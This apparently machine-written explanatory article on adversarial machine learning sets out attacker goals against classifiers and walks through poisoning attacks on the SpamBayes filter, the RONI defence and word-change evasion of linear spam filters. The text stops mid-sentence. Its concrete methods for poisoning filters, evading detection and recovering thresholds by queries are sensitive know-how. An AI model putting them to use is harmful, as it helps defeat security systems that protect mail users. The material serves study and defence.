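# What attackers of classifiers aim at: integrity, availability and privacy violations, targeted and indiscriminate attacks

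## How an attacker's goal is defined

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A learned classifier gets its rule from examples that people have already sorted. To build a spam filter, for example, someone marks a few thousand messages as spam or legitimate and runs a learning algorithm that finds which words tend to go with which mark. The resulting filter then sorts new mail. Virus scanners, network intrusion detectors and fingerprint locks work in much the same way, and somebody would profit from a wrong answer by any of them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what such people can do and how to stop them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam message could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable.

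An attacker's goal is defined by the result they want and how specific their target is. A spammer who wants advertisements to get past a spam filter is aiming for an *integrity violation*. A dishonest shopkeeper who wants the filter to send a competitor's incoming orders to the spam folder is aiming for an *availability violation*. Someone who wants to work out from the filter's answers what was in the private mail it learned from is aiming for a *privacy violation*. An attack is *targeted* if it goes after one or a handful of chosen messages, people or records, and *indiscriminate* if anything in a wide class will do. Researchers have used most of these terms since 2006, but the definitions have changed, and two people who use the same term may be measuring different things.

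### Errors, training data and queries

A spam filter can accept spam, which is a false negative, or block a legitimate message, which is a false positive. "Positive" here means harmful, as a positive medical test means disease. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, label malicious inputs 1 and benign inputs 0. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reverses the usual wording and describes an integrity attack as one that aims at false positives, which is correct only if the harmless class is the positive one. That usage is natural for a fingerprint lock, where a positive result means that the finger is the owner's, so accepting an impostor is a false positive. It is therefore useful to check which class an author calls positive before comparing numbers.

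Many spam filters score each message and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more real mail, so the designer has to decide which error is worse. Blocking real mail is fairly clearly worse. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli treat it as much more harmful than letting spam through, and they evaluated their filters only at settings that block at most 10% of legitimate mail.

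An attacker can interfere during training or at test time. In a training-time attack (also called "causative" or "poisoning"), the attacker alters the data from which the classifier learns. In a test-time attack ("exploratory", or "evasion" when the aim is to avoid detection), the attacker leaves the classifier unchanged and only chooses what to send it. Barreno and colleagues give an example of a training-time attack. Some weeks before sending the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", a spammer sends harmless mail with the line "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur in a message can't distinguish the two. If it retrains on the harmless version and learns to accept it, it will accept the pitch as well. The plan depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts, and it works badly for words like "Viagra" that already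 strongly indicate spam.

Many test-time attackers also learn about the classifier by sending it inputs, called queries, and studying the answers. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) points out that even a bare "Request denied" lets an attacker start mapping what the system accepts. The paper also notes that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. An attacker with no idea what kind of rule the classifier uses might need a number proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen queries.

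The form of the classifier's answer also affects how much an attacker learns from each query. A *label-only* classifier returns only its decision, while one with *score answers* also returns a number, such as the probability that a message is spam. Suppose a spammer swaps one word and the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.90. The spammer sees that the swap helped, keeps it and tries another. With label-only answers, the spammer would have seen "spam" both times and learned almost nothing. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, report that attacks using scores typically need fewer queries and succeed more often. They also define a query budget $Q$, the maximum number of queries the attacker may send.

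### Integrity, availability and privacy since 2006

The vocabulary comes from a group at Berkeley. In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. *Influence* separates training-time from test-time attacks, *specificity* runs from targeted to indiscriminate, and *security violation* is either integrity or availability. Their running example was an intrusion detector that labels each event in network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. An integrity attack on this detector gets intrusions classified as normal, so it relies on false negatives.

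Under the 2006 definition, an availability attack causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". Later summaries often mention only false positives. This narrower definition appeared in 2010 in a qualified form, which said that availability attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives both versions on one page. Its list of definitions includes errors of both kinds, but the explanation below the list mentions only blocked benign inputs.

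Defining an availability attack as a rise in false positives can misidentify the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues describe a spammer who poisons a filter until it blocks so much legitimate mail that the annoyed user switches it off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through. Every error along the way was a false positive, but the spammer's goal was to deliver spam. The 2010 paper describes a case with no classification errors. An attacker sends out a huge spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounce notices, vacation replies and angry letters. The victim can't find anything in the inbox, even though all of this mail is genuine and correctly labelled.

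Huang and colleagues also added privacy as a third violation: the attacker obtains information from the learner and so compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. They called it "qualitatively different" from the other two and gave it a section of its own. The 2010 framework makes it easy to see why it didn't fit. There, Barreno and colleagues had modelled an attack as a game in which the defender's total loss is

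$$\sum_{(x,y)} C(x, f(x), y),$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label, $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives it, and $C$ the cost of that combination. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate one spreads it over many. It's an elegant scheme, but everything in the sum depends on how the classifier labelled something. What an attacker has *learned* appears nowhere in it, so a filter could give away its users' secrets all day at a cost of zero.

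The Cagliari group around Biggio and Roli then defined the violations by their consequences rather than by the classifier's errors. For Biggio, Fumera and Roli, an integrity violation lets the adversary access the service or resource that the classifier protects, an availability violation denies legitimate users that access, and a privacy violation lets the adversary obtain confidential information from the classifier. Misclassification is the usual means of achieving these outcomes. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli emphasize the state of the system more. An integrity violation is evasion that leaves normal operation intact, an availability violation compromises the functions that legitimate users rely on, and a privacy violation reveals private information about the system, its users or its data.

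The consequence-based wording seems better. It covers both the flooded inbox and a filter that an attacker has made very slow without causing errors. It also applies to classifiers with more than two classes, where "false positive" has no obvious meaning (Barreno and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that their error analysis didn't extend easily to that case). But it is less precise, because "normal operation" is a matter of degree. If enough spam gets through, an integrity attack becomes an availability attack, and nobody has defined the threshold.

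Usage has been fairly stable since. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a textbook chapter, still sorts threats by three properties and treats the taxonomy as determining the cost model of a game. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, organises attacks differently but keeps privacy, integrity and availability as a separate way to describe the attacker's goal. It notes that privacy attacks compromise confidentiality even when the system functions normally.

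Specificity has had a quieter history, but there is a trap in it. The Berkeley papers call it a spectrum. At one end the attacker cares about a single input; a little further along, the attacker has a small set of intrusions and needs any one of them to work; at the far end the goal is "any false negative". So in 2006 the indiscriminate attacker was the *flexible* one, who needed a single success and didn't mind where it came from. By 2014 the standard example of an indiscriminate integrity violation had become maximising the fraction of malicious inputs that get through, and that attacker is greedy. The same word covers both, and they leave very different traces. (A further complication is that some authors, Javeri and colleagues among them, call an attack "targeted" when it aims at one particular wrong label, which Biggio and Roli call *error-specific*, as against *error-generic*.)

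### Goals as functions to maximise

Testing a filter requires a more precise description of the attacker's goal than words like "greedy" and "flexible". Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed writing the goal as an objective function, a formula that scores every possible attack by how well it serves the attacker. The violation and the specificity together determine the formula. The idea was partly older. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) trace it to *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* by Laskov and Kloft (2009), who had computed an optimal attack on one kind of anomaly detector and derived an upper bound on the damage.

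In Biggio and Roli's general formulation, the attacker chooses a set of manipulated inputs $D'$ from the feasible ones to maximise an objective $A(D', \theta)$, where $\theta$ is what the attacker knows about the system. The feasibility constraint matters because a virus that no longer infects anything is useless to its author, even if the scanner classifies it as harmless.

For a spam filter, let $f(x) = 1$ mean that the filter labels message $x$ as spam and $f(x) = 0$ that it accepts it. Let $H$ be the set of harmful messages, $L$ the set of legitimate ones, and $x'$ the attacker's reworded version of $x$. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The greedy spammer, whose goal is an indiscriminate integrity violation, maximises the fraction of harmful messages that the filter accepts:

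$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = 0].$$

A targeted integrity violation concerns one message $x_0$, such as a forged invoice sent to one accountant. The sum reduces to the single term $\mathbf{1}[f(x_0') = 0]$, which is 1 if the invoice gets through and 0 if it doesn't.

That yes-or-no function is hard to work with because it stays at 0 until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can't use it to tell which changes are helping. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore have the attacker push the filter's underlying score as far towards "legitimate" as possible. They also wanted the attacker to leave a margin, because a message that only just clears the threshold will fail as soon as the defender makes the threshold a little stricter.

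For an indiscriminate availability violation the sum runs over legitimate mail:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x \in L} \mathbf{1}[f'(x) = 1].$$

An attacker who wants other people's legitimate mail blocked can't reword it, so they have to change the filter rather than the message, turning $f$ into some worse $f'$, usually through the training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues prefer to count both kinds of error here, as in the 2006 definition. A targeted version would keep only the term for one message or one sender.

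Privacy needs a different sort of formula. The example that Biggio, Fumera and Roli give is an attacker who wants the biometric trait of one particular user of a recognition system, such as a fingerprint. The attacker sends queries, looks at the labels that come back, and tries to get the trait with as few queries as possible. Write $s$ for the secret, $\hat{s}$ for the attacker's reconstruction of it, $q$ for the number of queries, and $\tau$ for the accuracy at which the reconstruction becomes useful. The goal is then to

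$$\text{minimise } q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{accuracy}(\hat{s}, s) \ge \tau.$$

Taken literally, this makes sending few queries the attacker's goal and stealing the fingerprint a side condition, which is odd because the fingerprint is the reason for the attack.

One can turn the formula round. Let $a(Q)$ be the best accuracy that any strategy can reach with at most $Q$ queries. More queries never hurt, so $a(Q)$ never falls as $Q$ grows. The smallest number of queries that reaches accuracy $\tau$ is then simply the first $Q$ at which $a(Q) \ge \tau$. "Fewest queries for a given accuracy" and "most accuracy for a given number of queries" describe the same curve, read from different axes. So the attacker's goal can equally well be to

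$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{accuracy}(\hat{s}, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q \le Q.$$

Suppose the secret is a filter's threshold, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the attacker can write a message with any score they like. They send one that scores 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the threshold lies in the lower half, and if not, in the upper half. Each label-only answer halves the remaining interval, so its width is $1/1024$ after ten queries and less than a millionth after twenty. The same calculation gives both the number of queries needed to locate the threshold to one part in a thousand, which is ten, and the precision possible with ten queries, which is about one part in a thousand.

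The second formula rightly defines the violation by what the attacker learns, and treats the query budget as a condition the attacker works under. An attacker who recovers a fingerprint after a million queries has violated someone's privacy just as much as one who needed a thousand, and an attacker who sends three queries and learns nothing hasn't violated anything. Query budgets also apply to evasion attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) states the goal of an ordinary evasion attack as finding a misclassified input within $n$ queries, and counts the attack as a failure if the queries run out first. Huang and colleagues argued for this way of measuring evasion in 2011, when theorists were asking how many queries it takes to find a nearly optimal evasion. They objected that real attackers stop at the first message that is good enough, so it is more relevant to ask what an attack achieves with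 a fixed number of queries.

That objection applies to more than query counts. The whole approach assumes an attacker who acts rationally and always seeks the maximum, which few spammers do. An optimal attack is best read as a worst case for the defender, and is a poor forecast of the attacks a defender will actually see.

Whether an attack on privacy succeeds can depend on the system's privacy guarantee and the number of queries. Huang and colleagues describe a brute-force attack on a system that answers questions about a private database and adds random noise to the answers. The attacker already knows every record except one. For each value the missing record could have, the attacker simulates how the answers would be distributed, then queries the real system and picks the value that fits best. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record alters the probability of any given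 answer by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the system satisfies this guarantee with a small enough $\varepsilon$, and the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of records, the simulated distributions are too similar for the attacker to tell apart. The attack then fails with high probability, even with unlimited computing power.

### A worked example with 2,000 messages

A hypothetical mail server receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones in a week. Without an attack, its filter accepts 50 of the spam messages and blocks 10 of the legitimate ones, so it classifies 97% of the mail correctly. The table gives made-up but plausible figures for the same week under different attacks.

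| Attacker's goal | Spam accepted (false negatives) | Legitimate mail blocked (false positives) | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 10 | 97.0% |
| Integrity, indiscriminate | 600 | 10 | 69.5% |
| Integrity, targeted | 51 | 10 | 96.95% |
| Availability, indiscriminate | 40 | 700 | 63.0% |
| Availability, targeted | 50 | 11 | 96.95% |
| Privacy, at test time | 50 | 10 | 97.0% |

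In the indiscriminate integrity attack, spammers have reworded their mail and 60% of it now gets through. The filter and the legitimate mail haven't changed, so the false positives stay the same.

In the indiscriminate availability attack, the attacker has poisoned the training data so that the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam. The filter now flags more messages of every kind, including ten more spam messages than before, so an administrator who tracked only the share of spam caught would conclude that it had improved. Under the 2006 definition, an availability attack could also produce, say, 500 errors of each kind, leaving the filter no better than a coin toss.

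In the targeted integrity attack, the forged invoice gets through and raises the week's false negatives from 50 to 51. No administrator will notice, because if each spam message has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the weekly count varies by about seven either way through chance alone. The damage changes far more, and the cost function of Barreno and colleagues can measure it. If an ordinary piece of accepted spam costs the company 1 unit and the invoice costs 5,000, the false negatives rise by 2% while their total cost rises from 50 to 5,050. Similarly, the targeted availability attack adds only one false positive, but the blocked message is the order that a competitor wanted to stop.

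The flexible attacker described in 2006, who needs any one success, would also add just one false negative to the table. The counts alone can't distinguish this attack from the targeted one, but it is easier to carry out. If each message has a 5% chance of getting through, a spammer who must get one particular message through will usually fail. A spammer with 20 interchangeable versions of an advertisement gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, if the chances are independent.

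The privacy attack doesn't change the week's figures, because the 2,000 real messages get the same labels as before. The attacker sends some extra messages, reads the answers and learns the threshold, or some fact about the mail that the filter was trained on. A training-time privacy attack is a partial exception. Biggio, Corona and colleagues imagine an attacker who plants malicious PDF files with the marks of a certain author in a malware detector's training data, then tests whether other files with those marks are classified as malicious. The planted files may well cause some extra errors. Any trace of a test-time attack is in the queries. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs close to the line between accepted and blocked, which is where the ten messages of the threshold search would gather. But ten messages make a very small cluster, and avoiding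 detection is one reason, among others, for an attacker who needs only ten not to send a thousand.

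## Making a spam filter block legitimate mail: the SpamBayes experiments

In the 2,000-message example, the poisoned filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did the same to SpamBayes, a real open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, just by sending it mail to learn from. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues reviewed the attacks and tested a defence against them.

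SpamBayes labels each message legitimate, spam or unsure, and the third label makes errors harder to count. Nelson and colleagues treat a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as a blocked one, because the user has to sort through the unsure messages by hand to find it.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It records only whether a token occurs, and ignores how often and in what order. The scoring method comes from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. Let $b(w)$ be the share of the training spam that contains the word $w$, and $g(w)$ the share of the legitimate training mail that contains it. The raw score of the word is

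$$p(w) = \frac{b(w)}{b(w)+g(w)}.$$

A word that has turned up once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. Robinson therefore pulls the score towards a neutral value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + n\,p(w)}{s+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training messages that contain the word and $s$ sets how hard the pull is. With the default values $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the word seen once in spam scores 0.75, and a word the filter has never seen scores 0.5.

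To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. It multiplies the $n$ word scores together and computes how often a product that small would come up if the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \ln f(w)\Big),$$

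where $n$ now counts the words used and $F_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. A few very low word scores bring $S$ close to 0. The filter computes a second number $H$ in the same way from the reversed scores $1 - f(w)$, so a few very spammy words bring $H$ close to 0. The final score is $I = (1 + S - H)/2$. By default a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate and one above 0.9 as spam, and anything between is unsure.

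For a message with only two scored words, $S$ simplifies to $P(1 - \ln P)$, where $P$ is the product of the two scores. If both words score 0.11, the message gets 0.04 and goes to the inbox. If both score 0.83, it gets 0.91 and goes to the spam folder. With one of each, it gets 0.44 and is labelled unsure. Robinson intended this last result because he wanted the filter to be cautious when there is strong evidence both ways, as when a friend forwards a piece of spam to discuss it. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that people usually agree with the unsure label and find those messages hard to categorise themselves.

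An attacker can raise a word's spam score sharply with relatively few messages. Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "quarterly" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.11. The attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing "quarterly", and the filter retrains. The word now occurs in about 2% of the spam and still in only 0.4% of the legitimate mail, which hasn't changed, so its score rises to 0.83.

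The spam scores of common words are harder to raise. If "meeting" occurs in 100 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, the same 101 messages raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.16, whereas they raise the score of a word that the inbox has never contained from 0.5 to 0.995. Nelson (2010) points out in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that rare words are therefore the easiest to target, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants blocked. The attacker can get around this by raising the scores of a very large number of rare words at once.

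### The dictionary attack

Spammers were already adding innocent words to individual messages to get them past filters. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested how those words affect a filter trained on them. They added 102 words, picked at random from a list of 1,000 common English words, to every spam message in a public collection and trained a simple filter on the result. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which means the number of legitimate messages blocked, out of 2,412, rose from roughly 87 to roughly 235. The filter also caught slightly more spam than before.

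Nelson and colleagues put a whole dictionary into each attack message. Their attack requires only that the filter learn from some of the mail the attacker sends, which they call the contamination assumption. This assumption is mild, because filters have to keep up as spam changes, and many people retrain on everything they receive. The researchers also restricted the attacker, who can write anything in the body of a message but can't freely choose the headers, and whose messages all enter the training data as spam. Careful labelling by hand doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack messages are spam and the user labels them correctly.

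They wrote the attacker's goal as an objective function. Let $a$ be the attack message, $m$ the next legitimate message, $p$ the attacker's estimate of how likely each word is to appear in $m$, and $I_a(m)$ the score of $m$ after the filter has trained on $a$. The attacker wants to

$$\text{maximise}_{a} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\,\big[I_a(m)\big].$$

Each word has its own score, so adding one word to the attack doesn't interfere with the effect of another, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of any message containing it. An attacker who doesn't know what the next message will say should therefore include every possible token, including misspellings. No one could send such a message, but the researchers could simulate it, and they call it the optimal attack. As a practical approximation, they used two dictionaries: the 98,568 words of Aspell, a free spelling checker, and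 the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

The mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public test collection of 92,189 messages built around the mail of the energy company Enron. Barreno and colleagues drew inboxes of about 1,000 messages from it, half of them spam. About ten messages, or 1% of the training data, were attack messages. The table gives the average results.

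| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

Even the weakest of these attacks sends about one legitimate message in eight to the spam folder. The Usenet list is shorter than Aspell but does more damage because it includes more of the words people use when they write. By Nelson's count, about 26,600 of its words occur in the TREC mail, compared with about 16,100 of Aspell's.

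In inboxes of 10,000 messages, also with 1% contamination, Nelson found that the filter mislabelled 96% of legitimate mail under the optimal attack, 37% with the Usenet list and 18% with Aspell, counting messages marked unsure as errors. The two real word lists did clearly less harm than in the small inboxes. A small inbox contains fewer different words, so more of the words in new mail are rare or unknown to the filter, and the attack can easily make them look like signs of spam. That may explain some of the gap, though Nelson saw little difference between inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

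The figure of 1% understates the attack a little, because it counts messages, and the attack messages are enormous. Nelson and colleagues report that when 2% of the messages were Aspell attacks, those messages held seven times as many tokens as all the original mail. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list by a co-author of the 2004 study, suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one message. Nelson answers that an attacker can split the dictionary over several messages, which is true but requires sending many more of them. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, which fewer than 1% of the legitimate TREC messages exceeded, 101 copies of the Aspell dictionary would take about 2,000 messages. A shorter list of 25,000 Usenet words, which did about as much damage as Aspell in Nelson's tests, would need about 500. A limit would not rule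 out the attack, but it would multiply the number of messages needed several times and make the attack much easier to notice.

### The focused attack

A company bidding for a contract may want the customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid. It can send the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival, its products and its staff. This attacker has a much better estimate $p$ in the objective function, so the best attack message shrinks from a whole dictionary to the words of the target.

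How well this works depends on how many of those words the attacker can guess. Barreno and colleagues ran 35 such attacks at each level of knowledge, again with 1% contamination. The last column shows the results when the filter used a defence called RONI, which the next part explains.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled legitimate | Target labelled unsure | Target labelled spam | Target labelled legitimate, with RONI |
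|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% | 21% |

An attacker who guesses half the words in a message almost always keeps the filter from labelling it legitimate, but the filter usually labels it unsure rather than spam. As in the two-word example, the guessed words now look like spam and the others still look legitimate, so the filter has strong evidence both ways and gives the message a middling score. Someone who checks the unsure folder will still find the bid. To get it into the spam folder reliably, the attacker has to guess nearly every word, which is realistic mainly when bids follow a template.

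The words that the attacker misses become slightly less spammy, because the total amount of spam grows but the new spam doesn't contain them. In an inbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, the spam score of a word that occurs in 20 of each drops from 0.5 to 0.495 after 101 attack messages that leave it out. Wrong guesses don't hurt the attack, so the attacker can pad the message with unrelated words to disguise its purpose.

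Other versions of the experiment gave different results. In 2008, with 100 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000 and each word guessed with probability one half, the attack changed the target's label only 32% of the time. Nelson later reported over 90% with 101 attack messages and an inbox of 10,000. In that version, the attacker knew exactly half the words in every target, and Nelson excluded targets with 100 tokens or fewer. He considers the later set-up more accurate, but its results provide little evidence about short messages.

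### Rejecting training messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how each new message affects the filter before the filter learns from it. In the 2010 version, the defender draws 100 training messages and a separate "quiz set" of 100 messages from mail with known labels. The defender trains one filter on the training messages and another on the same messages plus the new one, then compares their results on the quiz set. After repeating this with three such pairs of sets, the defender averages the changes and rejects the new message if it makes the filter much worse at recognising either spam or legitimate mail. "Much worse" means more than three standard deviations below the median effect of 50 ordinary messages.

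RONI caught every dictionary attack message of every type, and each of them shifted the error rates by more than five standard deviations. Accuracy returned to its level with RONI and no attack. Against focused attacks, RONI removed only 7% of the messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them.

This failure follows from what RONI measures. Leaving aside that it checks spam and legitimate mail separately, it computes the average change in correct labels over the quiz set $Q$:

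$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{m \in Q}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m \text{ correct after}] - \mathbf{1}[m \text{ correct before}]\Big).$$

A quiz message contributes to this sum only if the new training message changes its label, which requires the two to share a good number of words. A dictionary message shares words with nearly everything, so it turns many terms negative. A focused message shares many words with its target but few with other mail. The target can't be in the quiz set because it hasn't been sent yet. Even an exact copy would be only one quiz message in a hundred, so mislabeling it would lower $\Delta$ by 0.01. Ordinary mail causes larger changes than that. In the small 2008 trial, some harmless spam reduced the number of correct labels by an average of 4.4 on a quiz set of 50, though the filter was trained on only 20 messages at a time.

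The average also gives every message the same weight, even though the message a targeted attacker has picked matters far more than the rest. A defender could add last year's bids to the quiz set and would probably catch some attacks on this year's bids, but would first have to guess correctly which mail an attacker wants to block.

RONI probably caught its 25% of attack messages by rejecting nearly all the messages in a few attacks, whose targets happened to resemble ordinary mail, and almost none in the others. The messages in one attack are close copies of each other, so they should tend to pass or fail together. The last column of the table fits this explanation, since about a fifth of the targets came through as legitimate. If RONI had removed a quarter of the messages from every attack, most of each attack would have survived and nearly all the targets would still have been mislabelled.

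RONI has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. It wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. The share of legitimate mail labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%, and the share sent to the spam folder rose from almost none to 0.3%. But the filter caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, apparently because some ordinary messages are confusing to learn from. Training took about a hundred times as long in the researchers' unoptimised version. They also warn that RONI may slow the learning of new kinds of spam, since the first examples of spam that looks like real mail may well lower accuracy on the old mail. RONI also needs clean, labelled mail to start with, which may not be available if the filter has already been poisoned.

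Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so they let the filter reset its two thresholds based on the scores it was currently producing. Legitimate mail then never went to the spam folder. But the filter labelled almost all spam unsure, even at 1% contamination, so the user would have to sort it by hand.

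Stern and colleagues had suggested moving towards 0.5 the scores of words that a stranger could easily guess, and relying more on the names and interests particular to each user. This ought to weaken a dictionary attack. It would do much less against a focused attack, because the person who would mount one is a competitor who knows those names.

### Why a spammer would want more false positives

The spammer's motive is less direct than the rival bidder's. As Huang and colleagues described, the spammer wants the user to get annoyed and switch the filter off, so an attack on availability becomes a means to an integrity violation. Nelson points out that users who keep the filter but search the spam folder for lost mail will also see the advertisements.

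The experiments show only the first step in this chain, that the filter mislabels legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues judge that even a 10% false positive rate makes a filter unusable, which seems right, but nobody observed what users do next. They might switch the filter off, but they might also reset it or install another one, in which case the spammer gains nothing.

A dictionary attack leaves the spammer worse off until the user gives up on the filter entirely. In the dictionary experiments, the share of spam that the filter caught rose from 80% to between 98% and 100%. If the user does give up, every other spammer benefits too, including those who sent no dictionaries. Stern and colleagues saw a related problem with their own attack, which needed all the big spammers to add common words to their mail. They compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, because any spammer who quietly left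 the words out would get more mail through than the competition. A dictionary attack needs only one sender, but each spammer still has an incentive to let somebody else do the work.

This may be why there is little sign of the attack in practice. Mason wrote in 2008 that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his own paper. Nelson reproduces some real messages that look suspiciously like them, full of rare words and advertising nothing, though these could have other explanations. Other filters share the technical weakness. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Availability Attack Case Study*, note that BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and the learning part of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm, and that the damage would depend on how much weight each gives to the algorithm's score.

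A competitor who mounts a focused attack has a stronger incentive, because the benefit is immediate and nobody else shares it. This attacker also wants the victim to keep trusting the filter, because a user who switches it off will see the bid. Two attackers can therefore use the same method and cause the same kind of error while hoping for opposite reactions from the user.

Spammers can also poison a filter to get their own mail through. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, to dilute the scores of the real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 advertisements delivered, and he concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". Nelson's version is far more efficient, but it relies largely on the user filing the attack messages as legitimate.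 The attacker sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the same headers as the later spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter labelled more than 80% of the attacker's later spam legitimate or unsure, compared with about 10% before. The attack is much less effective if the user files the messages as spam.

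## Evading a spam filter, a fingerprint check and an image classifier

A test-time attacker doesn't have to wait for the classifier to retrain, as a spammer who poisons SpamBayes does. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues simulated two test-time integrity violations. The first is indiscriminate because spammers try to get as much spam as possible past a filter. The second is targeted because an impostor tries to pass for one particular user of a system that checks faces and fingerprints.

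### The best word changes against a linear filter

A linear filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't, let $w_i$ be the word's weight, and let $w_0$ be a constant. The filter accepts the message if

$$g(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i < 0.$$

Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of real mail have negative ones. The spammer can add a word that the message lacks, or disguise a word it contains by misspelling it. Biggio and colleagues allow at most $n$ such changes per message and assume that the spammer knows every weight. The spammer's problem is then to

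$$\text{minimise}_{x'} \;\sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n.$$

The spammer can find the best $n$ changes without trying every combination of $n$ words. Each useful change lowers the score by the absolute value of that word's weight, whatever else the spammer changes, so the best $n$ changes are the $n$ that lower it most. The spammer goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adds each missing word with a negative weight, misspells each present word with a positive weight, and stops after $n$ changes.

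Suppose a filter uses only five words and has $w_0 = 0.3$. A spam message contains "pills", "free" and "thanks", so its score is $0.3 + 2.4 + 1.1 - 0.6 = 3.2$ and the filter blocks it.

| Word | Weight | In the message? | Best change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | +2.4 | yes | misspell it | 0.8 |
| meeting | −1.8 | no | add it | −1.0 |
| attached | −1.5 | no | add it | −2.5 |
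| free | +1.1 | yes | misspell it | −3.6 |
| thanks | −0.6 | yes | none | −3.6 |

Two changes get the message through, so the third and fourth in the table only add a margin of safety. No single change would be enough, because the score has to fall by more than 3.2 and the largest weight is 2.4. A spammer who started with the smallest useful change and worked upwards would need three.

Biggio and colleagues tried this attack on real mail from the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. They took the first 20,000 messages by date, trained eight filters on the first half and tested them on the second. Each filter used one of two common learning algorithms (a support vector machine or logistic regression) and a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. They altered every spam message in the test set and measured how much spam each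 filter caught on average across all the settings that block at most 10% of legitimate mail.

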